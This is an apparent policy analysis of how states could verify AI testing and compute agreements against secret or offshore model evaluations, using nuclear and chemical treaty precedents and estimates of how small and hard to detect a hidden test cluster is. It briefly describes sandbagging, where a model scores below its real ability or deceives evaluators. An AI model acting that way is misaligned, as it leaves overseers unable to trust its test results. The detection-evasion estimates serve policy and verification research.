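# Verifying AI testing and compute agreements against secret and offshore evaluation

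## What an AI testing or compute agreement would require

In an AI testing or compute agreement, states or companies accept limits on how they build artificial intelligence, or outside scrutiny of it. The parties might let outsiders test their models before release, promise not to run certain dangerous tests, or cap their computing power and report what they own. Proposals usually centre on the United States and China, because most of the leading developers work there, and draw on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. Arms control has long faced the risk that a party signs an agreement and then continues the banned activity where inspectors cannot see it. With AI, even quite small activities carry this risk, because testing a model takes a copy of the model and some chips, and both can be kept in an undeclared building or a third country.

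An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It might be a few hundred questions about laboratory technique, or a simulated network for the model to break into. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it.

Suppose a small company owns 16 H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia. Researchers use the H100 as a unit of computing capacity, so a cluster of other chips with the same total capacity counts as 16 H100-equivalents. One H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second when it works with coarsely rounded numbers. In practice training gets perhaps half of that speed, so the company's cluster does about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second, or roughly 10^22 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about two years on the same chips, or a week on 1,600 chips. When training ends, the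 company has a file of weights and can start testing what the model is able to do, which takes a small fraction of the computing used in training.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to check everything above the threshold.

### Three kinds of duty, and what a cheater gains

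The mildest requirement is that a developer give an outside body access to a model for testing before release and accept the result. China has similar domestic rules. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes how companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to complete security assessments and filings before launch. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, though no independent evaluator has an ongoing presence inside the lab. Because these duties apply to public services, a model that a company keeps for its own use would seem to fall outside them. An international agreement would also have to define when a developer must submit a model.

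Developers have a reason to test in secret because the official test has consequences. A developer who knows beforehand how a model will score can withhold one that would fail and submit a less capable version. The developer can also run something close to the official test repeatedly, adjusting the model until it passes while its underlying ability barely changes. A model that scores below its real ability, whether through its own behaviour or its developer's design, is said to be sandbagging. Chinese standards officials list models that deceive their evaluators among the risks in their latest safety framework, though Zhao points out that the framework is guidance without legal force. Private testing is not suspicious in itself, since it would be careless to submit a model without testing it first. A duty to submit therefore has to specify which private tests, or which results, the developer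 must disclose.

An agreement might also impose a duty to refrain from certain tests, because some tests can produce the hazard they are meant to detect. To learn whether a model can help design a pathogen, testers have to try to get the best design they can from it, and if they succeed, they have the design. Rival states might also want to rule out tests of a model's ability to attack each other's power grids. A party that cheats has the forbidden knowledge as soon as the test ends. An inspector who finds out a month later can punish the party but cannot take the knowledge back. Late discovery does less damage under a duty to submit, since a regulator can still keep the model off the market.

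Bans on research raise a similar problem, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt work on AI substantially smarter than humans. The treaty would restrict research that leads towards such systems and check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The paper argues that monitoring is somewhat easier because few people have the relevant skills, which it estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. This advantage probably would not carry over to tests, because running an existing test on an existing model takes much less skill than inventing a new way to train one, so more people would need watching.

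Caps and reports on computing power apply to chips. A party that cheats gains the use of unreported chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten call hidden capacity. Most of the benefit comes from being able to train a model in secret. The team doing so has to test the model during training to tell whether the run is working and deserves more money. Unreported chips also let a party rehearse for an official test or run a forbidden one. A ban on certain tests is therefore weak if the parties have no account of each other's chips, even when the ban does not mention computing.

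### Verification as justified confidence

Verification means giving one side justified confidence that the other is complying. This requires evidence that a suspicious rival would accept, which is more than the other side's word but less than certainty. An honest party needs such evidence as much as a suspicious one does, because it has no other way to answer a false accusation.

Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement on the assumption that the parties would distrust each other. If parties merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, they argue, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some, and that suspicion alone could make the agreement fail. Their draft therefore allows each of the two governments to gather its own evidence, alongside a shared technical body. Inspectors with enough access to determine what a chip is running could also learn things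 that a company or military would rather keep private, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the draft's drawbacks. They also concede that detecting secret violations does not stop open ones. Responding to a state that openly leaves the agreement and starts training would require sanctions and stronger measures.

For chip-based agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification by the three ways a cap can fail: monitored chips may do forbidden work, newly made chips may never reach a monitored site, and existing chips may stay hidden. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on monitored chips, even though they expect the search for hidden chips to break down first as thresholds fall. The proposals give less attention to that search and to tracking new chips. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic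 enforcement. This omission matters for secret and offshore testing because an evader would look for a host state that claims to enforce the rules but does not.

### Where the proposals put the thresholds

The Scher draft sets low limits. Parties could not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they would need approval and monitoring, and below 10^22 they could train freely. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison adds a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, which is a declared data centre whose chips and workloads inspectors can check continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

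The hardware limit helps enforce the 10^24 ban fairly well but does almost nothing to enforce the approval requirement at 10^22. The small company from earlier has 16 chips, just within the limit, so inspectors would not be monitoring them. Those chips would need about two years to reach 10^24, but they would pass 10^22 in about a week. From then on, the company would have to request approval, and no monitoring would prompt it to do so.

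Other proposals allow far more than the Scher draft. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The other four proposals they compare deal with verification methods and don't specify numbers.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed prohibited above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
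|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The proposed ceilings on training differ by a factor of a thousand. The licensing threshold proposed by Miotti and colleagues converts to roughly 50 to 100 H100s and Aguirre's to 500 to 1,000, depending on the numerical precision the chips use. Even the higher threshold is well below the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect external detection to start failing.

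Scher and colleagues justify a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. By the estimates they cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would have prohibited both. Anyone who thinks those models were harmless will find the limit hard to accept.

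Any compute threshold the parties choose will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 1/81 as much after four years, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is barely above the threshold where monitoring begins. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, improved efficiency by a factor of about 7 on its own. Such algorithmic progress is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Without limits on research, the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and looking for smaller clusters.

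The FLOP limits in all these proposals count only training, so a party could comply with them and still run any test on a finished model. Limits on the size or speed of a cluster are more useful against secret testing because they apply whatever the chips are used for, although even the strictest of them doesn't cover a test that fits on fewer than 16 H100s.

### What exists in late 2026

Very few of these requirements are in force. In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that hid a test from its auditor would therefore be breaking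 its commitment but not the law.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to request access to them for that purpose, including to source code. This power covers firms that do business in the EU market, but it gives no state a right to inspect another state. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses, where a government would have the most reason to test in secret.

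At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. Exchanging practices is much less than submitting models, because each side could learn how the other tests without learning what any model scored. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would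 staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi called for communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no arrangement for testing or inspection. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but he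 described no way for either side to check this.

No AI agreement with mutual inspection appears to be in force as of that date, and one is politically unlikely soon. In September Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty is missing, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that could grow into it. The exchange of testing practices could generously be read as a first step of that kind.

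## When an evaluation counts as covert or offshore

No AI agreement with inspections is in force, so negotiators would still have to define what counts as hiding a test. A developer can test secretly but domestically, or test abroad with the inspectors' knowledge, so an agreement needs separate terms for covert and offshore tests.

A covert evaluation is one that an agreement forbids or requires someone to declare, and that someone conceals from the inspectors. If a government openly runs a forbidden test, it breaks the agreement, but the test is not covert. A test that a company keeps secret is not covert either if no rule covers it.

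An evaluation is offshore if at least one of its parts (the model's weights, the chips that run them, the testers or the results) is in a jurisdiction the inspectors cannot reach. If Canada and Japan had both joined an agreement that let inspectors into each country, a Canadian company's test in Tokyo would not be offshore, because the inspectors could follow the company there. If the company tested its model in a country that had not joined, the evaluation would be offshore, because the inspectors would have no right to enter the building or ask for its records.

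A covert test can happen at the developer's own headquarters. An offshore test isn't covert if the company tells the inspectors beforehand what it will run and where, and gives them the results afterwards. The inspectors haven't been deceived, but they have to trust the company more than they would at home because they cannot watch the test. An agreement might still ban offshore tests for that reason, or accept them with extra paperwork.

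A developer that reports a test to inspectors, but not to competitors or the public, complies fully with a duty to declare, so ordinary confidential testing can continue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that protects the models, data and code. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026) similarly allows the treaty's organisation to request only the information it needs, and obliges it to keep what it learns about civil and military sites confidential.

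### Six tests and who answers for them

A hypothetical agreement imposes three duties. Developers must declare in advance any evaluation of how well a powerful model can attack a power grid. Nobody may run the version of that evaluation in which testers try to produce a working attack. Owners must report any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the Scher draft's threshold for monitoring.

A developer wants to run the declarable version without telling the inspectors. In the table, "home" is the developer's state, which has joined the agreement, and "host" is a state that has not.

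| Case | Weights | Chips | Testers | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre | home | home, reported | home | home |
| Hidden cluster | home | home, unreported | home | home |
| Foreign subsidiary | copy in host | host | host | host, then home |
| Rented chips | copy in host | host | home | home |
| Online evaluator | home | home | host | host, with records at home |
| Joint test by two parties | copy in host | host | staff of both parties, in host | both parties' home states |

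In the declared data centre, the inspectors know the building and the developer has reported its chips, so the only possible breach is of the duty to declare the test. Engineers can check whether the model does arithmetic without breaching anything, but if they run the grid test without declaring it, the evaluation is covert, even though the inspectors know about the machines. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for what runs in known data centres as a separate part of verification from looking for unknown ones, and inspectors have to do both. The home state answers for the breach because everything happened on its territory.

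Moving the same test to an undeclared cluster across town may also breach the duty to report chips, depending on the cluster's size. An owner with 12 H100s has no duty to report them, so the undeclared test is the only violation. An owner who runs only an arithmetic check on 500 unreported chips has breached the chip duty but has not run a covert evaluation. The home state is still responsible for a covert test on its territory, but other states will find it harder to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections, where an earlier system of the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes behind those sites were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon, though Iraq came close.

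A territorial rule fails when a developer tests its model through a foreign subsidiary. The developer sends a copy of the weights to a company it owns in the host state, whose local staff test the model on local chips and send the scores to headquarters. The host state is not a party to the agreement, so it has not breached it. If the agreement covers only tests on the parties' territory, the home state has arguably not breached it either, and the developer has avoided the rule lawfully. Baker's example of a territorial rule is an agreement among a few leading states that high-risk training runs "in their territories" would need an independent auditor's advance approval. Baker adds that states outside such an agreement would have to be cautious enough, far enough behind, or somehow deterred or blocked. That condition concerns what outside states do themselves. A territorial rule for tests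 would also need a condition about what the parties' own companies do in those states.

An engineer can rent chips abroad, upload the weights to them, start the test and read the scores without leaving her own country. The developer could argue that the test took place where the chips are. This argument seems weak, since the person who planned the test, ran it and learned from it was at home, but an agreement should settle the question explicitly. If it says that a test takes place wherever the weights, chips or testers are, the home state is responsible for any failure to declare the test. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the United States recently added restrictions on access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, aimed at Chinese organisations that rent chips they cannot buy. These restrictions are export controls and create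 no duty to declare a test.

When an outside evaluator abroad tests a model through an online interface, the weights and chips stay in the home state. The evaluator sends questions and receives answers but never holds the weights. The developer's servers can log both, and inspectors can ask to see the logs. This is a third-party evaluation, which the parties to many agreements would want to encourage. If the developer commissioned the grid test, it had to declare the test, and the home state is responsible if the developer did not.

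The evaluator might instead be an ordinary paying customer, and the developer might not know that a test occurred. Calling that covert would make developers liable for everything their customers type. A fairer rule would hold developers responsible for tests they commissioned, knew about or deliberately avoided learning about. But this rule would do little against the forbidden version of the test. A foreign evaluator who succeeds has a working attack in a state where no party to the agreement has jurisdiction.

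Two parties might also run a test together in the host state without telling the inspectors. Each sends staff, one or both supply weights, and both take the results home. Each has broken its own duty to declare, and the other's involvement is no excuse. If the host state were also a party and open to inspection, the test would be covert but not offshore, and the host would also have to answer for what happened on its territory. Joint evaluations are otherwise welcome, so the only breach is the concealment. In an agreement with only two members, it is hard to say whom they have deceived, unless they set up a shared inspectorate with duties of its own. Secret joint tests are mainly a danger to agreements with more members, where two large parties could learn something that the rest do not.

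### What the weapons treaties require abroad

An agreement can hold a state responsible for a test on four grounds: territory, nationality, corporate control and participation. Under nationality, a state regulates its own citizens wherever they are. Under corporate control, it regulates foreign companies that its own companies own or direct. Under participation, helping with someone else's forbidden act is itself a breach. The nuclear and chemical treaties use territory, nationality and participation, but contain little on corporate control.

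Under Article I of the test-ban treaty, each party undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, and to "prohibit and prevent" explosions at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, which sets out the American understanding of the text, explains that the duty to prevent is limited to these places because the negotiators recognised that a state might be unable to stop an explosion on the high seas or in another country.

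The second paragraph of Article I has no such limit. Each party must refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a nuclear explosion. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this is meant to keep a state from doing indirectly what it has agreed not to do directly, for instance by giving a corporation the money and technology to carry out an explosion on its behalf. A state that took part would violate the 1996 treaty even if another state or a private body set off the device somewhere the first state did not control. The earlier *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) has almost the same ban on participation and adds the word "anywhere", though it covers only explosions in the air, in outer space and under water.

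Article III requires each state party to prohibit private people and companies on its territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction or control, from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. Each party must also prohibit its own nationals from doing these things anywhere in the world, "in conformity with international law". This last duty covers only individuals, so a party must prohibit its citizens from helping with a nuclear test in a non-party state, but the nationality rule doesn't require it to prohibit its companies from doing so.

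Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, follows the same pattern but is stricter about criminal law. States must pass penal legislation against prohibited activities on their territory and extend it to their nationals anywhere, though again only if they are natural persons. As under Article III of the test-ban treaty, states must also give each other legal assistance. That assistance could matter for an offshore test if the money or staff passed through another party's territory.

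Neither text mentions subsidiaries, but the test-ban treaty may cover them indirectly. Article III obliges a state to stop companies on its territory from doing anything forbidden to the state itself, and Article I forbids the state to participate in an explosion elsewhere. The wording of these articles seems to imply that the home state must stop a parent company from equipping its foreign subsidiary for a test. This duty would not cover a subsidiary that acted without the parent's help.

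The test-ban treaty is also not in force. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Ratifications were still missing from nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, AP reported in August.

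More than 90 per cent of the treaty's 337 monitoring facilities are running, and they have detected all of North Korea's declared tests, but no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. AP reports that Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which they deny, and no state can use the treaty's inspections to check. Articles I and III are therefore useful models for drafting but a poor guide to how such duties work in practice.

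The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is in force, gives some idea of how many states pass the laws a treaty requires. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, reports that 153 states, or 79 per cent of its members, had fully implemented the prohibition on chemical weapons (OPCW, 2024). Only 131, or 68 per cent, had fully implemented the measure on acts abroad. An AI agreement that relied on the same kind of law would probably have gaps even among states that did not intend to cheat, and a company looking for a lenient home state would find them.

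### A clause for AI evaluations

An AI agreement could borrow much of this wording, with one large change. The test-ban treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, so taking part in one is always wrong. Most AI evaluations are useful, and a blanket ban on taking part in other people's would end the joint and third-party evaluations that an agreement should promote. The ban therefore has to apply only to tests that the agreement forbids, or that it requires someone to declare and nobody has. Such a clause might read:

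- No party shall carry out a forbidden evaluation anywhere, or a declarable one without declaring it.
- Each party shall prohibit such evaluations, and take reasonable steps to prevent them, wherever the weights, the chips or the testers are on its territory or under its control.
- No party shall knowingly cause, encourage or take part in such an evaluation anywhere. Supplying weights, chips, staff or money counts as taking part, and so does commissioning the results.
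- Each party shall make these acts crimes for people and companies on its territory, for its nationals anywhere, and for foreign companies that its own companies control.

The clause can only be as good as its definition of an evaluation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators chose not to seek a technical definition of a nuclear explosion in the test-ban treaty because they thought it unnecessary and probably troublesome. An AI agreement would need a definition, because testing a model and using it both consist of giving it tasks and examining its answers. The definition would have to list the subjects covered and include some measure of how systematic the questioning must be, so that a security engineer who asks a model three questions about her own network doesn't have to file a declaration.

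The nuclear test-ban treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, because a state could otherwise gain military knowledge from an explosion it called peaceful. An AI agreement would face the same loophole, so whether a clause applies should depend on what the testers do with the model, regardless of whether they call the exercise research, quality control or a product demonstration.

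Preparations are harder to regulate. The test-ban negotiators rejected a proposal to ban them as unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also wanted to keep its ability to resume testing if it left the treaty. An AI agreement should probably still have a rule for one preparatory step, sending the model's weights to the host state. That may be the last step taken at home, and under the clause above it is a breach only if an undeclared evaluation follows. A separate duty to declare every export of a powerful model's weights would cover the transfer itself, but it would also burden companies that only want to serve foreign customers from foreign data centres.

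The clause adds little to a territorial rule in the cases of the declared data centre and the hidden cluster. It does defeat the engineer's argument about rented chips, because her presence in her home country is enough for the clause to apply. Each government in the joint test is in breach twice, for running an undeclared evaluation and for helping the other run one.

The extra paragraphs cover both companies in the foreign subsidiary example. The ban on taking part applies to the parent company, which supplied the weights and asked for the scores. The paragraph on controlled companies applies to the subsidiary itself, which matters if it trained its own model and asked headquarters for nothing. Control is easy to establish when the parent owns every share, but much less clear when it has a 40 per cent stake and a veto over the budget. The host state may also object to another government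 making criminal law for companies registered there, and may forbid them to hand over records. Neither weapons treaty extends its nationality rule to companies, so negotiators could not cite either as precedent and would have to argue for the paragraph on controlled companies on its merits.

The clause only partly covers the online evaluator. A developer that commissions the grid test from abroad without declaring it is in breach. If a developer unknowingly sells the evaluator access, it is not in breach as long as its government has taken reasonable steps, which might include making developers keep records of their largest customers. The clause applies to the evaluator itself only if some of its staff are nationals of a party.

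Published weights leave a larger gap, because once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, a tester in the host state needs nothing more from the developer. The clause could treat publication as supplying the weights, but a developer who publishes them does not knowingly take part in any particular test. To prevent dangerous tests of such models, an agreement would have to restrict publication itself, which would be far more contentious than a duty to declare.

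### Enforcement where inspectors cannot go

A sceptic could reply that the clause does nothing where it is most needed, because inspectors have no access in a non-party state, however the parties word their promises to one another. Even a right to inspect any site at short notice would not apply there, because the host never granted it. Outsiders cannot easily make up for this by monitoring from a distance. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computations, so verification without the other side's cooperation has limited use. A host state that has not joined the agreement has little reason to cooperate.

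This is true of the test site, but most offshore tests also involve people, companies and weights at home. A foreign subsidiary's parent probably has a record of transferring the weights, a budget for the work and managers who have read the results. An engineer renting chips has a contract and a bill. Staff who travelled to a joint test come home, where inspectors could interview them if the agreement allows it. All of this would be evidence of a breach under the broader clause, but only of lawful activity under a purely territorial rule. The broader clause also gives an employee with doubts about the project an offence to report.

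The parties can also avoid having to prove what happened in the host state. Baker and colleagues point out that a party with something to hide may refuse to cooperate, and that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. A similar rule for model weights would require a developer to account for every copy of a powerful model. If the developer could not say where a copy went, it would be in breach, even if nobody learned how that copy was used abroad. The rule would catch some careless companies along with the dishonest ones. It also assumes that inspectors can tell how many copies there were, which is difficult because a file can be duplicated in moments.

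How much this achieves depends on who is cheating. If a company is deceiving its own government, the home state has police, courts and a reason to use them, and criminal liability for employees could make an offshore test hard to staff. If the home government ordered the test, it will not prosecute anyone. Other parties would then need evidence from their own intelligence services, and the clause would only define what they have to prove. The consequences might resemble those in Article V of the test-ban treaty, under which members could suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

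If the host state tests its own model with its own people and chips, the clause does not apply, because no party has taken part. The only legal remedy is to persuade that state to join the agreement.

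## How small a secret evaluation can be and what could detect it

Even a well-drafted ban on secret tests works only if someone detects them. Inspectors who cannot enter a site must rely on what they can see or measure from outside, mainly buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use. The more chips a test needs, the more there is to detect.

### The hardware for one test

A model with 1 trillion weights fills 1 terabyte of memory if the developer stores each weight in one byte (8 bits). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the model in their 1.28 terabytes, with some room left for the text it is processing. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one piece of text, so this example assumes that 100 billion are active at a time.

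A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, so a billion tokens take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active weights. The H100's peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second is for 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. This estimate assumes that the chips reach a tenth of that peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory while a model is writing. Sixteen H100s would then process the billion tokens in about 17.5 hours. If the software calculates with 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and the test takes about 35 hours. Even if they reached only 2 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the test would take about a week.

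If each answer, including the model's reasoning, takes 10,000 tokens, the developer can generate 100,000 answers with a billion tokens. That is enough to run a 500-question test 200 times, which would be more than enough to rehearse an official test.

The cluster would draw about 16 kW, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's whole-facility figure of roughly 1 kW per H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total draw at about twice the rated power of its chips, which would bring the cluster to 22 kW. Both estimates are less than half the 50 kW that a rapid charger for electric cars can draw. The cluster is just within the Scher draft's limit, so the hardware would be legal even if an inspector found it by chance.

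Tests of agents use much more computing. The model works through a long task by itself, perhaps with a web browser or a command line, and testers usually repeat each task because the results vary. A test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt would use 20 billion tokens, or 4 × 10^21 FLOP. This would take the same 16 chips two to four weeks, or 100 chips two to five days. A programme fifty times larger, with a trillion tokens, would occupy 1,000 H100s for 12 to 23 days and draw about 1 MW. Some agent tests also need ordinary computers to simulate a network or run the model's code, but these aren't AI chips and an agreement would probably not count them.

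The token counts are assumptions, and a very thorough developer might exceed them. But a developer with too few chips can usually wait longer for the results.

Some AI research fits on similarly small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. The billion-token test uses twice as many chips but a fifth as much computing. Scher calls clusters of 8 H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that would reliably find them all, although he did not analyse detection himself.

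### How large data centres show from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs bulky equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an observer would see at data centres of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very large commercial buildings |
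| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these facilities fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A facility a tenth of that size has no cooling towers, and its chillers look like those on a hospital roof. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

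Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is few enough to check individually. At 100 kW, there are millions of ordinary businesses to rule out in the United States alone. The utility also has to hand over its records, and a site with its own generator may not appear in them.

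*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, was more optimistic about detecting heat, calling infrared imaging particularly promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. It also warned that an owner might build underground or discharge heat into a large body of water, and that energy monitoring might catch only large violations. The warning about scale matters more for tests, because 16 kW of heat doesn't need to be masked when the office next door gives off as much.

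Other signals help little. The heavy data traffic in a training cluster runs between its own chips and never reaches the public internet. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but someone has to place them near the site. They can therefore be used to confirm a suspicion, but not to search a whole country.

The best direct evidence on satellite images comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that judges from an image whether a site is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster. The misses are consistent with the account of cooling equipment, but four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many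 larger sites the program was tested on, so its perfect score on those is also hard to interpret. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

All of this assumes that the owner is not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner is, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They also say that researchers have barely studied active concealment, so the range is uncertain.

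### How much computing nobody has located

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one. Epoch AI runs the most thorough public search. Its staff start from news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then study permits and company disclosures, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The search first covered 13 large American sites, which Epoch AI estimated had about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

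Coverage therefore grew quickly with effort, and a government with spy satellites could presumably find more. But the database contains mostly very large sites. By Epoch AI's count, it has since grown to 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 GW for computing equipment. The average is about 160 MW per site, sixteen times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to begin failing. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

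Counting chips accounts for more of the world's AI computing capacity than counting buildings does. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data can be traced to the company that owns them. These figures probably measure computing capacity rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Most of the traceable capacity belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates together owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

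Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

Even the size of the remainder is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a correction in April removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the "Other" category because the estimate had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. That correction was as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

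Most untraced chips probably sit in the racks of companies that have never had a reason to publish their purchases, and a party could declare them when it joined an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors also tracked every new chip from then on, they would have to search for hidden chips only once. These counts could therefore do a lot to limit secret training. They would do much less to limit secret tests, because the estimated smuggled capacity alone would supply about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100s, and a single untracked cluster would be enough to run a test. Ownership records also don't show who uses the chips or what for. Epoch counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, whoever is running a model on them.

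### A data centre on the seabed

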